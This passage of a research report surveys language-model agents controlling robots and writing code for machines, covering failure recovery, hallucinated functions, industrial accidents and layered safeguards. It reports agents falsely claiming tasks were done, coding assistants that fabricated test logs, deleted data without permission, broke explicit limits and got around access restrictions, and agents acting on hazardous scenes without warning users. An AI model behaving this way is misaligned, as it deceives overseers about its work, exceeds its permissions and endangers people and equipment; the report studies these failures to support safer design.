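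In *RoboARCade*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split on 22 simulated tasks in which agents move the gripper directly, without writing a control program. GPT-6 Astra's next try at the same step succeeded 33% of the time after a near miss and 22% of the time after a wrong approach. When the older GPT-5.6 Sol retried after a wrong approach, it chose a wrong approach again 76% of the time and recovered only 2% of the time.

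### Naming the hidden cause

An agent might fail to escape a trap because it doesn't understand what went wrong, or because it understands but can't carry out a fix. To distinguish these causes, Xie and colleagues took failed first attempts at eight tasks with hidden geometry or physics. They gave a fresh agent the record of each failure and one more try, varying how much they told it. Each level of feedback in the table includes the information in the rows above it.

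| What the agent learned | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43.3% | 28.6% | 27.8% |
| How far the result was from the goal | 53.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| The hidden cause | 93.3% | 71.4% | 61.1% |
| A repair that works | 83.3% | 85.7% | 58.3% |

Telling Opus 5.5 the cause of the failure raised its recovery rate from 43% to 93%, although it still had to devise the repair itself. It could therefore make the necessary movements in almost every case but had often failed to diagnose the problem. Sonnet 5.5 still failed in almost 40% of runs after being told the cause, so it also had trouble with execution. Across the benchmark, Sonnet 5.5 held the object on its first grasp 30% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5.

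These percentages come from 14 to 18 failures per model, each retried twice at every level. Xie and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 did slightly worse with a ready-made repair because it followed the steps too rigidly. But its successes fell only from 28 to 25 out of 30 runs, which could easily be chance.

In 51% of the attempts in which the GPT and Opus models missed the cause of an odd result, they blamed an imprecise movement and adjusted the speed, force or distance. The longer wait in the gripper program is the same kind of adjustment. In another 33% of these attempts, they took the odd result to be a normal part of the scene.

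Agents also repeated mistakes with obvious results, so poor eyesight can't be the whole explanation. In one task, a card weighted at one end tips off a shelf if the robot slides that end out first. After this happened, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 slid the same end out first in 10 of 11 retries. In another task, one of four identical-looking boxes is an empty carton that collapses when the robot stacks things on it. Across four models, the stack collapsed again in 15 of the 17 attempts that followed a collapse. Agents that knew the cause succeeded every time on both tasks.

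### Four cubes and a transparent lid

In one LEAF task, the robot has to put two red cubes into a red box and two blue cubes into a blue box. An almost invisible lid covers the blue box. Xie and colleagues describe three runs by Opus 5.5 on this same scene.

In the first run, the agent wrote a short script that found the red and blue pixels in the camera image and calculated where to grip. The script located the cubes accurately, and the robot picked them up and released them over the right boxes. The agent reported success, although both blue cubes were lying on the lid.

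A new agent then received the record of that run and was told that the run had failed. While holding a blue cube, it ordered the gripper down to 4.5 cm, but the gripper stopped at 6.14 cm. The agent decided that it had touched the front wall of the box. It moved the cube further in and lowered it again, and the gripper stopped at the same height. A wall should not have been in the way at the second position, so the two matching stops suggested a flat surface across the opening. The agent instead concluded that the cube had reached the floor of the box. It released the cube and used the rest of its budget on small sideways adjustments.

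Another fresh agent got the same record and was also told that a lid was holding the cubes at the height of the rim. It closed the empty gripper and lowered it slowly towards 4 cm. The gripper stopped at 6.14 cm, which confirmed that something was there. The agent put the gripper just below the edge of the lid, pushed the lid off sideways and placed the cubes, looking to check that the first blue one had dropped inside. The job took 35 movement commands.

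Both retries produced the same sensor reading, so the evidence was available each time, but only the agent that already knew about the lid interpreted it correctly. In 36 attempts at this task during the main test, four models never removed the lid.

Agents claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts at this task and one other. In the other task, transparent end caps make a phone too long for the box it seems to fit. The 85% figure applies only to these two tasks, where the failure is unusually hard to see. In a comparison across all 40 tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol had a false-claim rate of 22%.

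In 69% of their false claims on the two tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 mentioned something unexpected in their written reasoning and then explained it away. They had looked at the scene after the last release in only 14% of cases. Looking again wouldn't have been enough, because a clear lid barely shows in an image. The agent has to suspect that a surface is there and press on it. When Xie and colleagues told Opus 5.5 to verify every part of the goal, its success rate rose only from 0% to 13%, compared with 88% when it knew the cause.

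### Steps that come undone

A later movement can also undo a step the robot has already completed, as when closing a lid knocks finished blocks off their marks. LEAF records this for 13 tasks. It happened in 36% of Opus 5.5's attempts and in about half of GPT-6 Astra's and Sonnet 5.5's. The agents restored everything they had lost in only 10% to 32% of those attempts.

According to Xie and colleagues, agents rarely recheck a step after marking it complete. A PLC program can respond in the next scan if the "part held" signal turns off, but an agent that works from images will miss the change unless it requests another image and checks the completed step again.

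### What an agent learns from a failed attempt

Success within three attempts partly measures luck, since an agent can avoid a slip on its second try without having learned anything. Xie and colleagues therefore compared agents that remembered their earlier attempts with agents that did not, using the 34 tasks whose scenes reset.

| Model | First attempt | Three attempts, no memory | Three attempts, with memory |
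|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45% | 62% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 58% | 79% |

Less than half of the improvement comes from extra tries, and the rest comes from memory. The team varied what Opus 5.5 could remember after 57 failed first attempts. It recovered in 14 cases with no memory and in 22 with only the earlier images and verdicts. Adding the robot's replies, such as where each movement had stopped, raised this to 29, and the full record, which also included the agent's commands and reasoning, raised it to 36. The replies contain evidence that a camera image doesn't show, such as the 6.14 cm stop.

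Seeing a successful attempt also helps an agent do a task, but it didn't make one agent better at telling whether it had finished. Sharma and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra study one successful run before it tried the same task in a new scene. Its score on five tasks rose from 53.5% to 73.0%, mostly because it no longer wasted its budget on a bad approach. But it still falsely claimed success in 12 of the 50 trials, the same number as without the example.

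### Five rules in the prompt

LEAF-Lite is a harness that Xie and colleagues made by adding five rules to the agent's instructions, with no new tools or software:

- Before doing something irreversible, test the assumption behind it with a small movement that can be undone.
- Look again after every release, and check each part of the goal before finishing.
- Whenever a step is complete, check all the earlier ones too.
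- After a failure, write down what happened and change an important decision, such as which object to use or which way to push, and not only the speed or a small offset.
- Treat an unexpected stop or movement as a sign that some belief about the scene is wrong, and test it.

The team tried the rules with GPT-6.1-Sol on all 120 versions of the tasks.

| Measure | Without the rules | With LEAF-Lite |
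|---|---|---|
| Success on first attempt | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Success within three attempts | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Restoration of undone steps | 25% | 60% |
| False completion claims | 22% | 14% |
| Tokens per run | 5.0 million | 3.5 million |

The gain on the first attempt was six more successes out of 120, which may be chance. Over three attempts the gain was 18, as would be expected if the rule about changing an important decision after a failure helped. Xie and colleagues wrote the rules after studying failures on these same tasks, so they may suit LEAF better than other work. However, the rules don't mention any particular task or object.

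The three-attempt scores also depend on help that a factory may not provide. LEAF's evaluator reports every failed attempt to the agent, even if the agent has just claimed success. On a real machine, a false claim of success would end the job unless a person or sensor checked the result. Someone would also usually have to put the parts back before a second attempt.

### When the picture can't settle it

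One possible check is to have a second model judge from camera footage whether the machine succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts, mostly by real robots. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would earn about 0.50. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.77. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on close contact, where the model must judge, for example, whether a peg is fully in its hole.

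The models did much better when the answer depended on which object had moved. When the evidence was ambiguous, Gemma-4-31B, the model whose reasoning the team examined, tended to call the attempt a success. Longer reasoning did not fix this. Cropping the image to the part that shows the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 2.3 percentage points. Some of the recordings include force measurements or sound, which might resolve cases that images can't, but the models received only images. The team did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so current models may do better.

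*Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes similar errors by an agent controlling a robot. The agent reported that it had pushed down a toaster's lever when the bread had not gone down, and it let go of a plug that it wrongly believed was fully in its socket. The agent could sense contact only indirectly, from images and the width of the gripper opening, whereas a switch in the toaster would have shown clearly whether the lever was down.

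### From simulation to a real robot

Bai and colleagues also ran five of their tasks on a real robot arm, with a person judging the result. Across 650 attempts, Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 80.0% in simulation to 39.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 75.4% to 56.9%. Objects slipped, depth readings were noisy, and the two cameras' estimates of an object's position sometimes differed by up to 1.5 cm.

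Opus 5.5's success rate fell further when it wrote programs (from 90.0% to 36.0%) than when it took one action at a time (from 66.7% to 42.0%). In successful attempts, the agent often put an object down, looked at it and nudged it into place. In one failure, an Opus 5.5 program placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, and the agent wrongly reported that the job was done.

The simulated results have other weaknesses. The hand-written rules that decide success can be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) gives the example of a bottle-shaking task whose rule counts an attempt as a success once the bottle is 3 cm off the table, even if the robot never shakes it. Simulated sensors can also be unrealistically precise. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026), a detector separated true successes from false ones partly by speed differences of about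 one part in a thousand, which a real robot's sensors would not pick up.

LEAF covers only one arm at a table, and CodeActionBench uses a single starting scene for each task. Agents in both tests can mix direct commands with scripts and look at the scene between steps. In CodeActionBench, the four most successful set-ups used at least 85% of their tool calls to submit programs, but the model still saw the result of each program before writing the next. These tests therefore measure how well a model supervises a running robot, whereas a finished PLC program or G-code file usually runs without that supervision.

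## What changes when a programming error becomes a movement?

Running a program to test it may be expensive and harmful when the program controls a physical machine, and this changes which mistakes deserve the most attention. Much of the advice on AI-written code is based on the assumption that a test run costs little and does no harm.

### The least dangerous mistake

In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, Willison (2025) uses "hallucination" in the narrow sense and argues that invented names do little harm, because a call to a missing function produces an error as soon as the code runs. The programmer can then fix the call or give the error message to the model, and a coding agent does this without help. A false statement in an essay produces no error message, so a reader has to check it by hand.

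Willison thinks the real risk is mistakes that a compiler or interpreter doesn't catch immediately. AI-written code usually looks tidy, with sensible names and convincing comments, which can make a programmer careless. He advises against trusting any code until you have seen it work.

In *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, Krycho accepts this ranking but disagrees with Willison's suggestion that programmers who lose confidence after the first invented function give up too early. Krycho considers their reaction sensible because whether a function exists is among the easiest things to check about a program, and a tool that gets this wrong will also get subtler things wrong.

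In code that controls machines, Krycho's warning is useful when an invented name turns up. A model that invents `release_gently()` for a gripper has probably not seen the manufacturer's manual, so there is reason to doubt its assumptions about the gripper's force and timing too. But a lack of invented names is little reason to trust a program. In the wiper study, models given a full list of signals stopped inventing signals but still chose the wrong one.

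Willison's ranking holds for machines if something checks every name before anything moves. A PLC compiler does this for function blocks, and a simulator can run a Python program to the end without moving a real arm. The ranking is weaker when the first real run is also the first test. Suppose a model writes these lines for a robot arm:

```
arm.set_speed(1.0)      # metres per second
sleep(0.5)
arm.stop_smoothly()     # no such function
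```

The programmer gets an error message, as Willison says, but only when Python reaches the third line. By then the arm is moving and the program has failed to stop it. If the invented name had been in the first line, the arm would never have moved. The danger of an invented name depends on where it is in the program.

An error may be worst in a branch that rarely runs, such as the routine for a dropped part. The program can complete a hundred normal cycles and then crash the first time a part falls. Willison also warns about untested branches, and on a machine many of these handle faults.

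### Half a second at one metre per second

The three-line program was meant to move the arm 0.5 m. Suppose the arm's own controller cancels a speed command if no new command arrives for another half second. The arm then travels a further 1 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.5 m before it even begins to brake. With a steady deceleration a, the full unplanned distance is:

```
distance = v × t + v² / (2a)
```

If the brakes slow the arm by 5 m/s every second, they add 0.1 m, for a total of 0.6 m. At 2 m/s, the arm travels 1.0 m during the same delay and 0.4 m while braking. The total of 1.4 m is more than twice as far because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. These braking and timeout values are only examples. Without a timeout, the arm would continue until it reached a limit or hit something, or until somebody pressed the emergency stop.

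### A stopped program and a stopped machine

What a machine does after its program crashes depends on the last command and on the hardware. A robot arm told to go to a position will typically finish the movement and hold still, but one told to move at a set speed may keep going. An air valve with a return spring goes back to its resting position when its electrical signal ends, while a latching valve stays where it was. Either valve can be the wrong choice for a particular crash, since a spring that opens a gripper's jaws drops the part and a latch that keeps them closed can trap a finger.

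A stopped machine can move again. In June 2016, an assembly line at the Ajin USA plant in Alabama stopped, and a 20-year-old worker entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. According to Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016), the robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) found that the company lacked procedures to prevent machinery from starting during maintenance.

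A driverless forklift killed a man in a similar way in December 2015. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* explains that these vehicles stopped when a sensor detected an obstacle and stayed stopped until a worker removed it. This one had stopped with its forks raised, but nobody had pressed its emergency stop. Clearing the obstacle reset the vehicle, and the forks came down on the worker, according to the 2018 copy of the report in eLCOSH, an online workplace safety library.

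An early robot death also began with a fault elsewhere in the system. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes how a worker at a Ford plant in 1979 was sent to fetch parts by hand because of a problem with the automated inventory system. A one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind.

None of these accidents involved AI, but in all three a person entered the machine's space because the automation had stopped or gone wrong. So an invented function that halts a production line can create a risk even if the halt itself is harmless, because somebody has to go and find out what happened.

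### Restoring the file does not restore the part

A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a program in seconds, but this won't repair a gouged block of steel or a dropped casting. The difference from ordinary software is one of degree, since deleted data can also be lost for good. But people can protect data by backing it up in advance, which is impossible for a worker's hand.

Physical changes also complicate the repair loop that Willison recommends. A corrected program on a desktop computer can usually start again from the same input, but on a machine the second run starts wherever the first one ended. If the gripper program crashes with the part in the air, and the repaired version begins by opening the jaws, it will drop the part, even though the same code may work correctly from the machine's starting position.

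### A correct command that comes too late

A desktop program's answer is usually still right if it comes a second late, but a sorting gate on a conveyor has to move while the part is in front of it. At the typical rate of 10 to 100 scans a second, a command that comes one scan late is 0.01 to 0.1 seconds late. A conveyor running at 1 m/s carries the part 1 to 10 cm in that time, which may be enough for the gate to miss the part or strike it. In the CycleBench example, the one-scan delay only made a light come on late.

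A model that controls a robot directly has a larger timing problem. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control robot arms by choosing one movement at a time. In simulation it missed a moving target on a conveyor, and on real robots it sometimes described a correction too late to carry it out.

A finished PLC program avoids that delay because it runs without consulting the model.

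### Legal values that cause harm

A compiler can check that a speed is a number, but not that the number is safe in a particular room. If a model writes 2.0 instead of 0.2, the program still compiles. In G-code, a missing unit command can turn a shallow groove into a deep one without changing any of the numbers.

*RoboCritics* (2026) describes a system that looks for problems in the movement a robot program produces. After a model writes the program, the system runs it and uses separate checks to look for collision risks, unsafe gripper positions and excessive joint speeds in the recorded path.

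The text of a program isn't enough to tell whether a robot arm will move safely. When the arm is almost straight, moving its hand slowly along a line can require one of the joints to turn dangerously fast. The program gives only the hand's speed, and how fast the joint must turn to produce it depends on the arm's position at that moment.

Another example is the runaway robot dog in the experiment that Ilie and colleagues later repeated. Claude had largely written the program it was running. The speed and walking time were both legal values, but their product was greater than the distance to the other team's table.

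The wrong value can also come from the model's map of its surroundings. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, Claude Fable 5 had to turn videos of an office into a map, locate a drone on it and plan a route between rooms. Errors in the map carried over into the later steps, and the model flew a real drone into a wall it mistook for a doorway. In simulation, Claude Fable 5 had matched or beaten the reference solution on four of the task's five parts, but this could not make up for the bad map.

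A valid change to a machine's software has already injured someone. On 24 May 2019, a worker was labeling pallets beside an automated guided vehicle, a driverless truck that moves goods around a plant. The vehicle's software had excluded the area until someone changed it to mark the area as "free". The vehicle put down a pallet of tile where she was working and pinned her between two pallets. A colleague tried the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. The worker dislocated and fractured her hip. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* gives this account, citing OSHA's accident summary 116785.015 as its only source.

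"Free" was a valid setting, and the vehicle acted on it as designed. The software had no information that a person worked there. The account does not mention AI or explain who made the change and why, but a model asked to find more storage space could easily make the same edit, and a syntax check would not catch it.

### Which failure is most likely to go unseen?

Shallow domain knowledge is the most likely of the three failures to reach the motors unnoticed. The resulting code compiles, and it can pass tests if the person or model that wrote them shares the same misunderstanding. A simulator reproduces only the effects that somebody built into it. In PLCWorld, about one in six of GPT-5.5's runs broke a safety rule, even though the programs executed.

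Failed self-correction comes second. A repair usually begins after a check has failed, so somebody already has a reason to look closely. But the repair can remove the warning and leave the fault in place, as when a model declares its own `PartHeld` variable to satisfy the compiler. A false claim that the job is done can have the same effect, because people stop looking once they believe it.

Invented names are the least dangerous of these errors, as long as every name is looked up before the machine first moves. They are more dangerous in Python code that runs directly on a robot, and more dangerous still if a controller silently ignores settings it does not recognise.

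Nobody seems to have counted all three failures on the same machine, so this order is a judgement based on which errors each check can catch. It also doesn't reflect how bad the result will be, since an invented stop command that gets past the checks can do far more harm than a badly timed warning light.

### Has AI-written code already caused damage?

Nobody appears to have publicly traced an injury, or damage in a working factory, to code that a language model wrote for a physical machine. The closest cases come from experiments.

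In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of a real robot arm through Codex. The agent looked at camera images, then wrote and ran programs to move the arm. In one test, the user asked it to wipe a green object with a cloth. The object was a bare computer memory module, and the cloth was visibly wet. The agent rubbed the module with the cloth without warning the user, although the wrist camera showed the module clearly.

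In another test, the agent poured water over a memory module. Sun and Zhang describe this task in two ways. In their text, the agent carries a cup along a path over the module, but the instruction printed with the photographs is to pour the liquid onto the circuit board. If the second version is right, the agent did what it was told, and its failure was that it didn't warn the user.

They ran each test once and set up the hazards deliberately, so the results show that such damage is possible but not how often it would happen. Sun and Zhang also used simulation to test requests of this kind, in which the user meant no harm but the scene made the task dangerous. The agents reached an unsafe state in 71% to 100% of these tasks, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. None of them declined or asked for confirmation first. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 71% with little reasoning to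 94% with a lot. Sun and Zhang attribute this increase to more capable agents being better at finishing the task.

In the wet cloth case, GPT-6 Astra moved the arm without connecting the relevant picture to the fact that water is bad for electronics. Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the model could almost certainly explain the danger if asked.

Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots because GPT-6 Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe or physically unreasonable movements, some of which damaged hardware. Nobody was hurt. The damage did not come from AI-written code, because the model chose each target position itself and ordinary software converted the targets into joint movements.

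### Why a case might leave no record

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that AI-written code for machines is safe, because accident records contain little information about programs. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" list the date, the industry, whether anyone died and a short description such as "Employee Incurs Concussion When Struck In Head By Robot", but they have no column for the program or who wrote it.

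The full entries can be just as vague about causes. OSHA's *Accident Report Detail* describes an April 1986 accident with a lathe that read its program from tape. After two cuts, as the operator was about to make a third, the machine drove its turret, the part that holds the tools, into the workpiece. The turret head broke loose and hit the lathe's door, which struck the operator and broke his hip. The only cause given is that the machine "apparently malfunctioned", which could mean a wrong number on the tape, an electrical fault or a worn part.

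Researchers run into the same problem. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* examines 369 accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured their operators. The researchers had to infer the root causes from basic details such as the type of accident, the injured body part and the work procedure.

Even a thorough investigator might not discover that a model wrote the faulty line, because an engineer may have asked a model for a draft, changed half of it and saved the result under their own name. Smaller accidents may never reach an investigator. A broken tool or a ruined part is an ordinary cost for a machine shop, and a company has little reason to publicize it.

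### The record for ordinary software

Coding assistants' failures are much better documented in ordinary software, because users complain in public. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 GitHub reports about 13 AI coding tools and models. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates. Human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during normal use and rated 326 of those high or critical in severity. The table shows some of the categories, and one incident can belong to several.

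| What the assistant did | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 221 |
| Deleted or overwrote data, code or system files without permission | 134 |
| Got around an access restriction | 100 |
| Claimed to have done something without evidence | 86 |
| Made up evidence, such as a test log | 53 |
| Called a function or attribute that did not exist | 10 |
| Imported a package that did not exist | 1 |

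Invented functions and packages account for at most 11 of the 547 incidents (2%), which fits Willison's ranking. But the method also favours a low count, because Al Hasan and Biswas left out ordinary bugs that had no wider effect, and a programmer who fixes an invented name in a minute is unlikely to report it as a safety failure. The count suggests that invented names seldom lead to serious reported harm in ordinary software, but it does not show that they are rare.

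Al Hasan and Biswas also list "agentic hallucination" as a contributing factor in 136 incidents. They use the term for false beliefs about the state of a system, a much broader category than invented names. In one case, an assistant relied on an eight-day-old notes file, concluded that a working website's login system was broken, and proposed to delete and rebuild it. The equivalent on a machine tool would be planning a cut from last week's record of the clamp positions.

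Other incidents involved choices that were valid but harmful. In one, Claude Code set up an enterprise-grade database for a small set of development data, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. Every setting was valid, as in the accident with the automated vehicle, and no error message appeared.

The consequences in the catalogue are digital, financial or legal. The most common were degraded systems (411 incidents), lost data (170) and security breaches (101), and none of the categories covers injury or damage to equipment. This is probably because the reports came from GitHub, where people who use coding assistants mostly write ordinary software. Al Hasan and Biswas warn that severe, visible failures are overrepresented in issue reports, and that the reports cannot be used to calculate a failure rate per task. No comparable collection exists for code that controls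 machines, because factories rarely discuss their control programs in public.

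## What keeps a wrong program from doing harm?

A wrong program usually has to get past the programming language, simulation, a human reviewer, a slow first run, any run-time guards and the machine's own safety system before it can injure someone. The early layers catch particular mistakes in the code. The safety system limits what the machine can do without examining the code, so it works whatever the mistake was.

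### A small language for robots

A model can write almost anything in Python, including calls to functions that do not exist. A restricted language accepts only a short list of commands. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeBot, a system that uses such a language for a wheeled robot with an arm.

Commands in VeBot's Robot Control Language include `forward 3`, `grasp "bottle"` and `goto 0, 0, 90`, where the last number is the direction the robot should face. Each command runs a complete function that already exists on the robot. Programs can also contain conditions and loops.

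After the model writes a program, a compiler checks it in three steps. First, every word and symbol must be legal. Second, each command must have the right form, so `goto 1, 4` fails because the direction is missing. Third, the program must define variables before using them, keep numbers within range and start the robot's mapping software before navigating. This last rule is a small piece of domain knowledge that isn't built into Python. The compiler reports several errors at once, each with its line number and cause, and the model tries again.

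VeBot then checks the instructions against the robot's current map and its list of detected objects. `forward 3` requires enough free space ahead, and `grasp` requires the object to be within the arm's reach. VeBot runs the instructions that pass, updates the map and checks the next ones. If a destination is in an area the robot has not yet seen, the robot drives to the nearest point it can reach on the known map and looks again. If an instruction would cause a collision, the model receives the reason and rewrites that part.

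Nie and colleagues compared VeBot with three methods in which models write Python. On 35 simulated household tasks, VeBot succeeded more than 88% of the time with each of five models, and no other method reached 60%. The table shows success rates on 15 tasks with a real robot. All methods except the first allowed up to five rounds of repair.

| Model | Python, no checks | Python with error messages | Python with error messages and the model's own checks | VeBot |
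|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | 20.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 26.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33.3% | 40.0% | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen-32B | 33.3% | 40.0% | 53.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 93.3% |

"Success" here means only that the code ran without errors or failures such as collisions. A program that fetched a cup instead of the requested bottle could count as a success. The experiment also introduced the language and both sets of checks together, so it can't show which of them helped most.

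A restricted language stops all invented commands, because the compiler rejects any command that is not on the list. It stops errors of domain knowledge only where someone has written that knowledge as a rule. For example, no rule forbids opening the gripper while the bottle is over the floor. VeBot also updates its record as if every instruction it approves had worked, although a real grasp may fail. Failed self-correction can get through too, for example if the model sets an undefined variable to zero just to satisfy the compiler.

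VeBot runs its checks before each stretch of movement. Nie and colleagues leave handling unexpected changes to future work, so the robot needs another safeguard in case a person steps in front of it after a check.

### Testing against a simulated plant

In virtual commissioning, engineers connect the control program to a simulated plant before it runs on the real machine. Often the program runs on the actual controller, and only the equipment is simulated. This is the closed-loop simulation used in PLCWorld, applied to one particular installation.

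Simulation exposes an invented Python function if the test reaches the line that calls it. Engineers can test branches that rarely run by making the simulated robot drop a part as often as they like. Simulation also catches many errors of domain knowledge, as ABB's simulator did with the taller box, but it can only catch errors whose effects the plant model includes.

Suppose the jaws of a real gripper take between 0.3 and 0.8 seconds to close, depending on the air pressure. If the simulated jaws always close in 0.4 seconds, a program that waits 0.5 seconds for them to close will pass every test. If the simulation instead picks a closing time at random from the full range, with all times equally likely, the wait is too short in 60% of runs. The chance that ten runs all miss the problem is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000.

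A failed repair that only lengthens the wait to 0.8 seconds will still pass every run unless the engineer also simulates a missing part. The gripper's closing times should come from measurements or the manufacturer, since a model that got the gripper wrong in the program may make the same mistake in the simulation. Collision proofs for machine tools have a similar weakness, because they depend on an accurate map of the clamps.

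### A reviewer who knows the machine

An engineer who works with the machine may know things that the simulation leaves out, for example that the air pressure drops whenever the press next door starts. This makes human review most useful against shallow domain knowledge. The reviewer can check what each sensor means, what happens after a power cut and whether the program can restart safely from the middle of a job.

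A compiler is more reliable than a reviewer at spotting an invented function with a sensible name, so it makes sense to run the compiler first. To catch failed self-correction, reviewers should compare each repair with the previous version. If the only change is to a time value, such as from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, the model has probably treated the symptom rather than the cause.

Asking someone to watch the machine and step in when it goes wrong is a weaker form of review. The European Union's new machinery safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires designers to take account of ergonomic principles, one of which is to avoid monitoring that needs long periods of concentration.

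### The first run at low speed

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers three modes of operation: automatic, manual at reduced speed and manual at high speed. Under the 2025 revision, operators should be able to lock the mode selector in each position, for instance with a key, according to ANSI, the US standards organization. Reduced speed means at most 250 mm per second, according to the machinery safety company IBF Solutions. In manual mode, the operator typically has to hold an enabling switch, and the robot stops when they let go.

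Low speed makes many mistakes less harmful. In the earlier example, the arm whose stop function did not exist was moving at 1 m/s and travelled an unplanned 0.6 m. With the same timeout and braking values, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s would travel 0.25 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.125 m before braking and less than 0.01 m while braking, or about 0.13 m in all.

But a slow run can hide errors in timing. Suppose the jaws need 0.6 seconds to close and the program starts the lift after 0.5. At 1 m/s, the arm can rise up to 100 mm before the jaws have closed, and they miss the part. At a tenth of that speed, it rises at most 10 mm, and the jaws may still catch the part. The program can then pass its first run and fail in production. Engineers should therefore raise the speed in steps and keep everyone out of reach until the program has run at full speed.

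A first run also tests only the branches it uses, which seldom include the routines for handling faults.

### Run-time guards

A run-time guard is fixed code that checks commands while the machine is running and blocks those that break a rule. For the gripper, an engineer could write a single line of Structured Text:

```
ArmUp := ArmUpRequest AND (PartHeld OR JawsOpen);
```

The generated program can set only `ArmUpRequest`. The engineer's line controls `ArmUp`, the output that moves the arm. If the program requests a lift after half a second and the jaws are still closing, neither `PartHeld` nor `JawsOpen` is on, so the arm stays down. The `JawsOpen` condition lets the arm rise when it is empty and the jaws are fully open.

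This guard works whether the early lift came from poor domain knowledge or a bad repair. But it doesn't correct the program, which may continue as though the lift had started on time and open the jaws in the wrong place. Preventing that requires another rule or a program that checks the arm's position.

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, tested a guard for teams of robots directed by the language model GPT-5.4-mini. In the first test, a simulated drone searched for a victim, and a rover then drove to the position the drone found. In the second, software stood in for a humanoid robot and a robot dog that carry objects.

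The model writes a plan from a list of skills. Before each step, the guard, which contains no language model, checks that:

- the robot has the requested skill;
- the arguments are valid and match the user's request;
- the step is the next one allowed in the workflow;
- the robot is in a suitable state;
- any value that the step needs, such as the victim's position, is available and valid.

Each test had 20 missions, and the researchers introduced a fault in eight of them. In the drone and rover missions, the faults included unavailable robots, destinations outside the permitted area, and a missing or corrupted position for the victim.

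| What the model had | Planned actions that exist, drone and rover | Invalid steps sent, drone and rover | Invalid steps sent, humanoid and dog | Faults blocked in each test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill list | 51% | 53% | 94% | 0 of 8 |
| Skill list | 96% | 23% | 29% | 0 of 8 |
| Skill list and workflow rules | 96% | 23% | 26% | 0 of 8 |
| The same, plus the guard | 96% | 0% | 0% | 8 of 8 |

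The skill list removed most of the invented actions, much as the signal list did in the wiper study. Adding the rules to the prompt did almost nothing to stop invalid steps from reaching the robots. To rule out luck in the planning, Liu and colleagues ran the same set of plans for the humanoid and dog with and without the guard. Without the guard, 9 of the 35 steps sent were invalid, compared with none when it was used.

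In the drone and rover test without the guard, all eight faulty steps were sent to the robots, and six made a robot move. One rover kept driving towards a destination outside the permitted area until the mission's 300-second limit. When the victim's position was corrupted, the model tried to estimate it from the surrounding text and sent the rover anyway.

The mistakes also became harder to see as the model received more information. One request was to carry a red cube to a "rooftop helipad", which was not one of the robots' known locations. Without a skill list, the model invented a skill. With the list, it chose a real skill but kept the impossible destination. With the workflow rules as well, it sent the robot to `dropoff`, a real location that nobody had asked for. A check that only looked up names would have accepted this last plan, but the guard rejected it because the destination did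 not match the request.

The guard blocked all eight faults, but each was of a kind its rules covered. With so few faults, the 95% confidence interval for the block rate extends down to 68%. Liu and colleagues also ran the system on a physical humanoid and robot dog, but only twice and without introducing faults. They note that the guard does not handle failures within an approved skill, such as a missed grasp.

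Guards can also enforce rules about materials. *LabGuard* (2026) describes a system that turns written laboratory rules into checks on a robot's actions. One check blocks a transfer that would release chlorine gas by mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach.

### Protection that the program can't change

A safety check that runs on the same computer as the generated program can fail along with it. Industrial machines therefore usually have a separate safety system, with its own controller, sensors and connection to the motor power. This controller stops the motors if, for example, the gate opens, someone presses an emergency stop button or a joint exceeds its speed limit, regardless of what the generated program commands. The generated program must have no way to change the controller's settings.

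Under the EU regulation, a machine with an interlocked gate must not start dangerous movements until the gate is closed, and it must receive a stop command whenever the gate opens. If someone could reach the moving parts before they stop, the gate must also stay locked until the danger has passed. If a component of the interlock fails, the machine must stop or be unable to start. Releasing an emergency stop must only allow a restart, not cause one. The regulation treats emergency stops as a backup for other protection, since they depend on someone seeing the danger in time.

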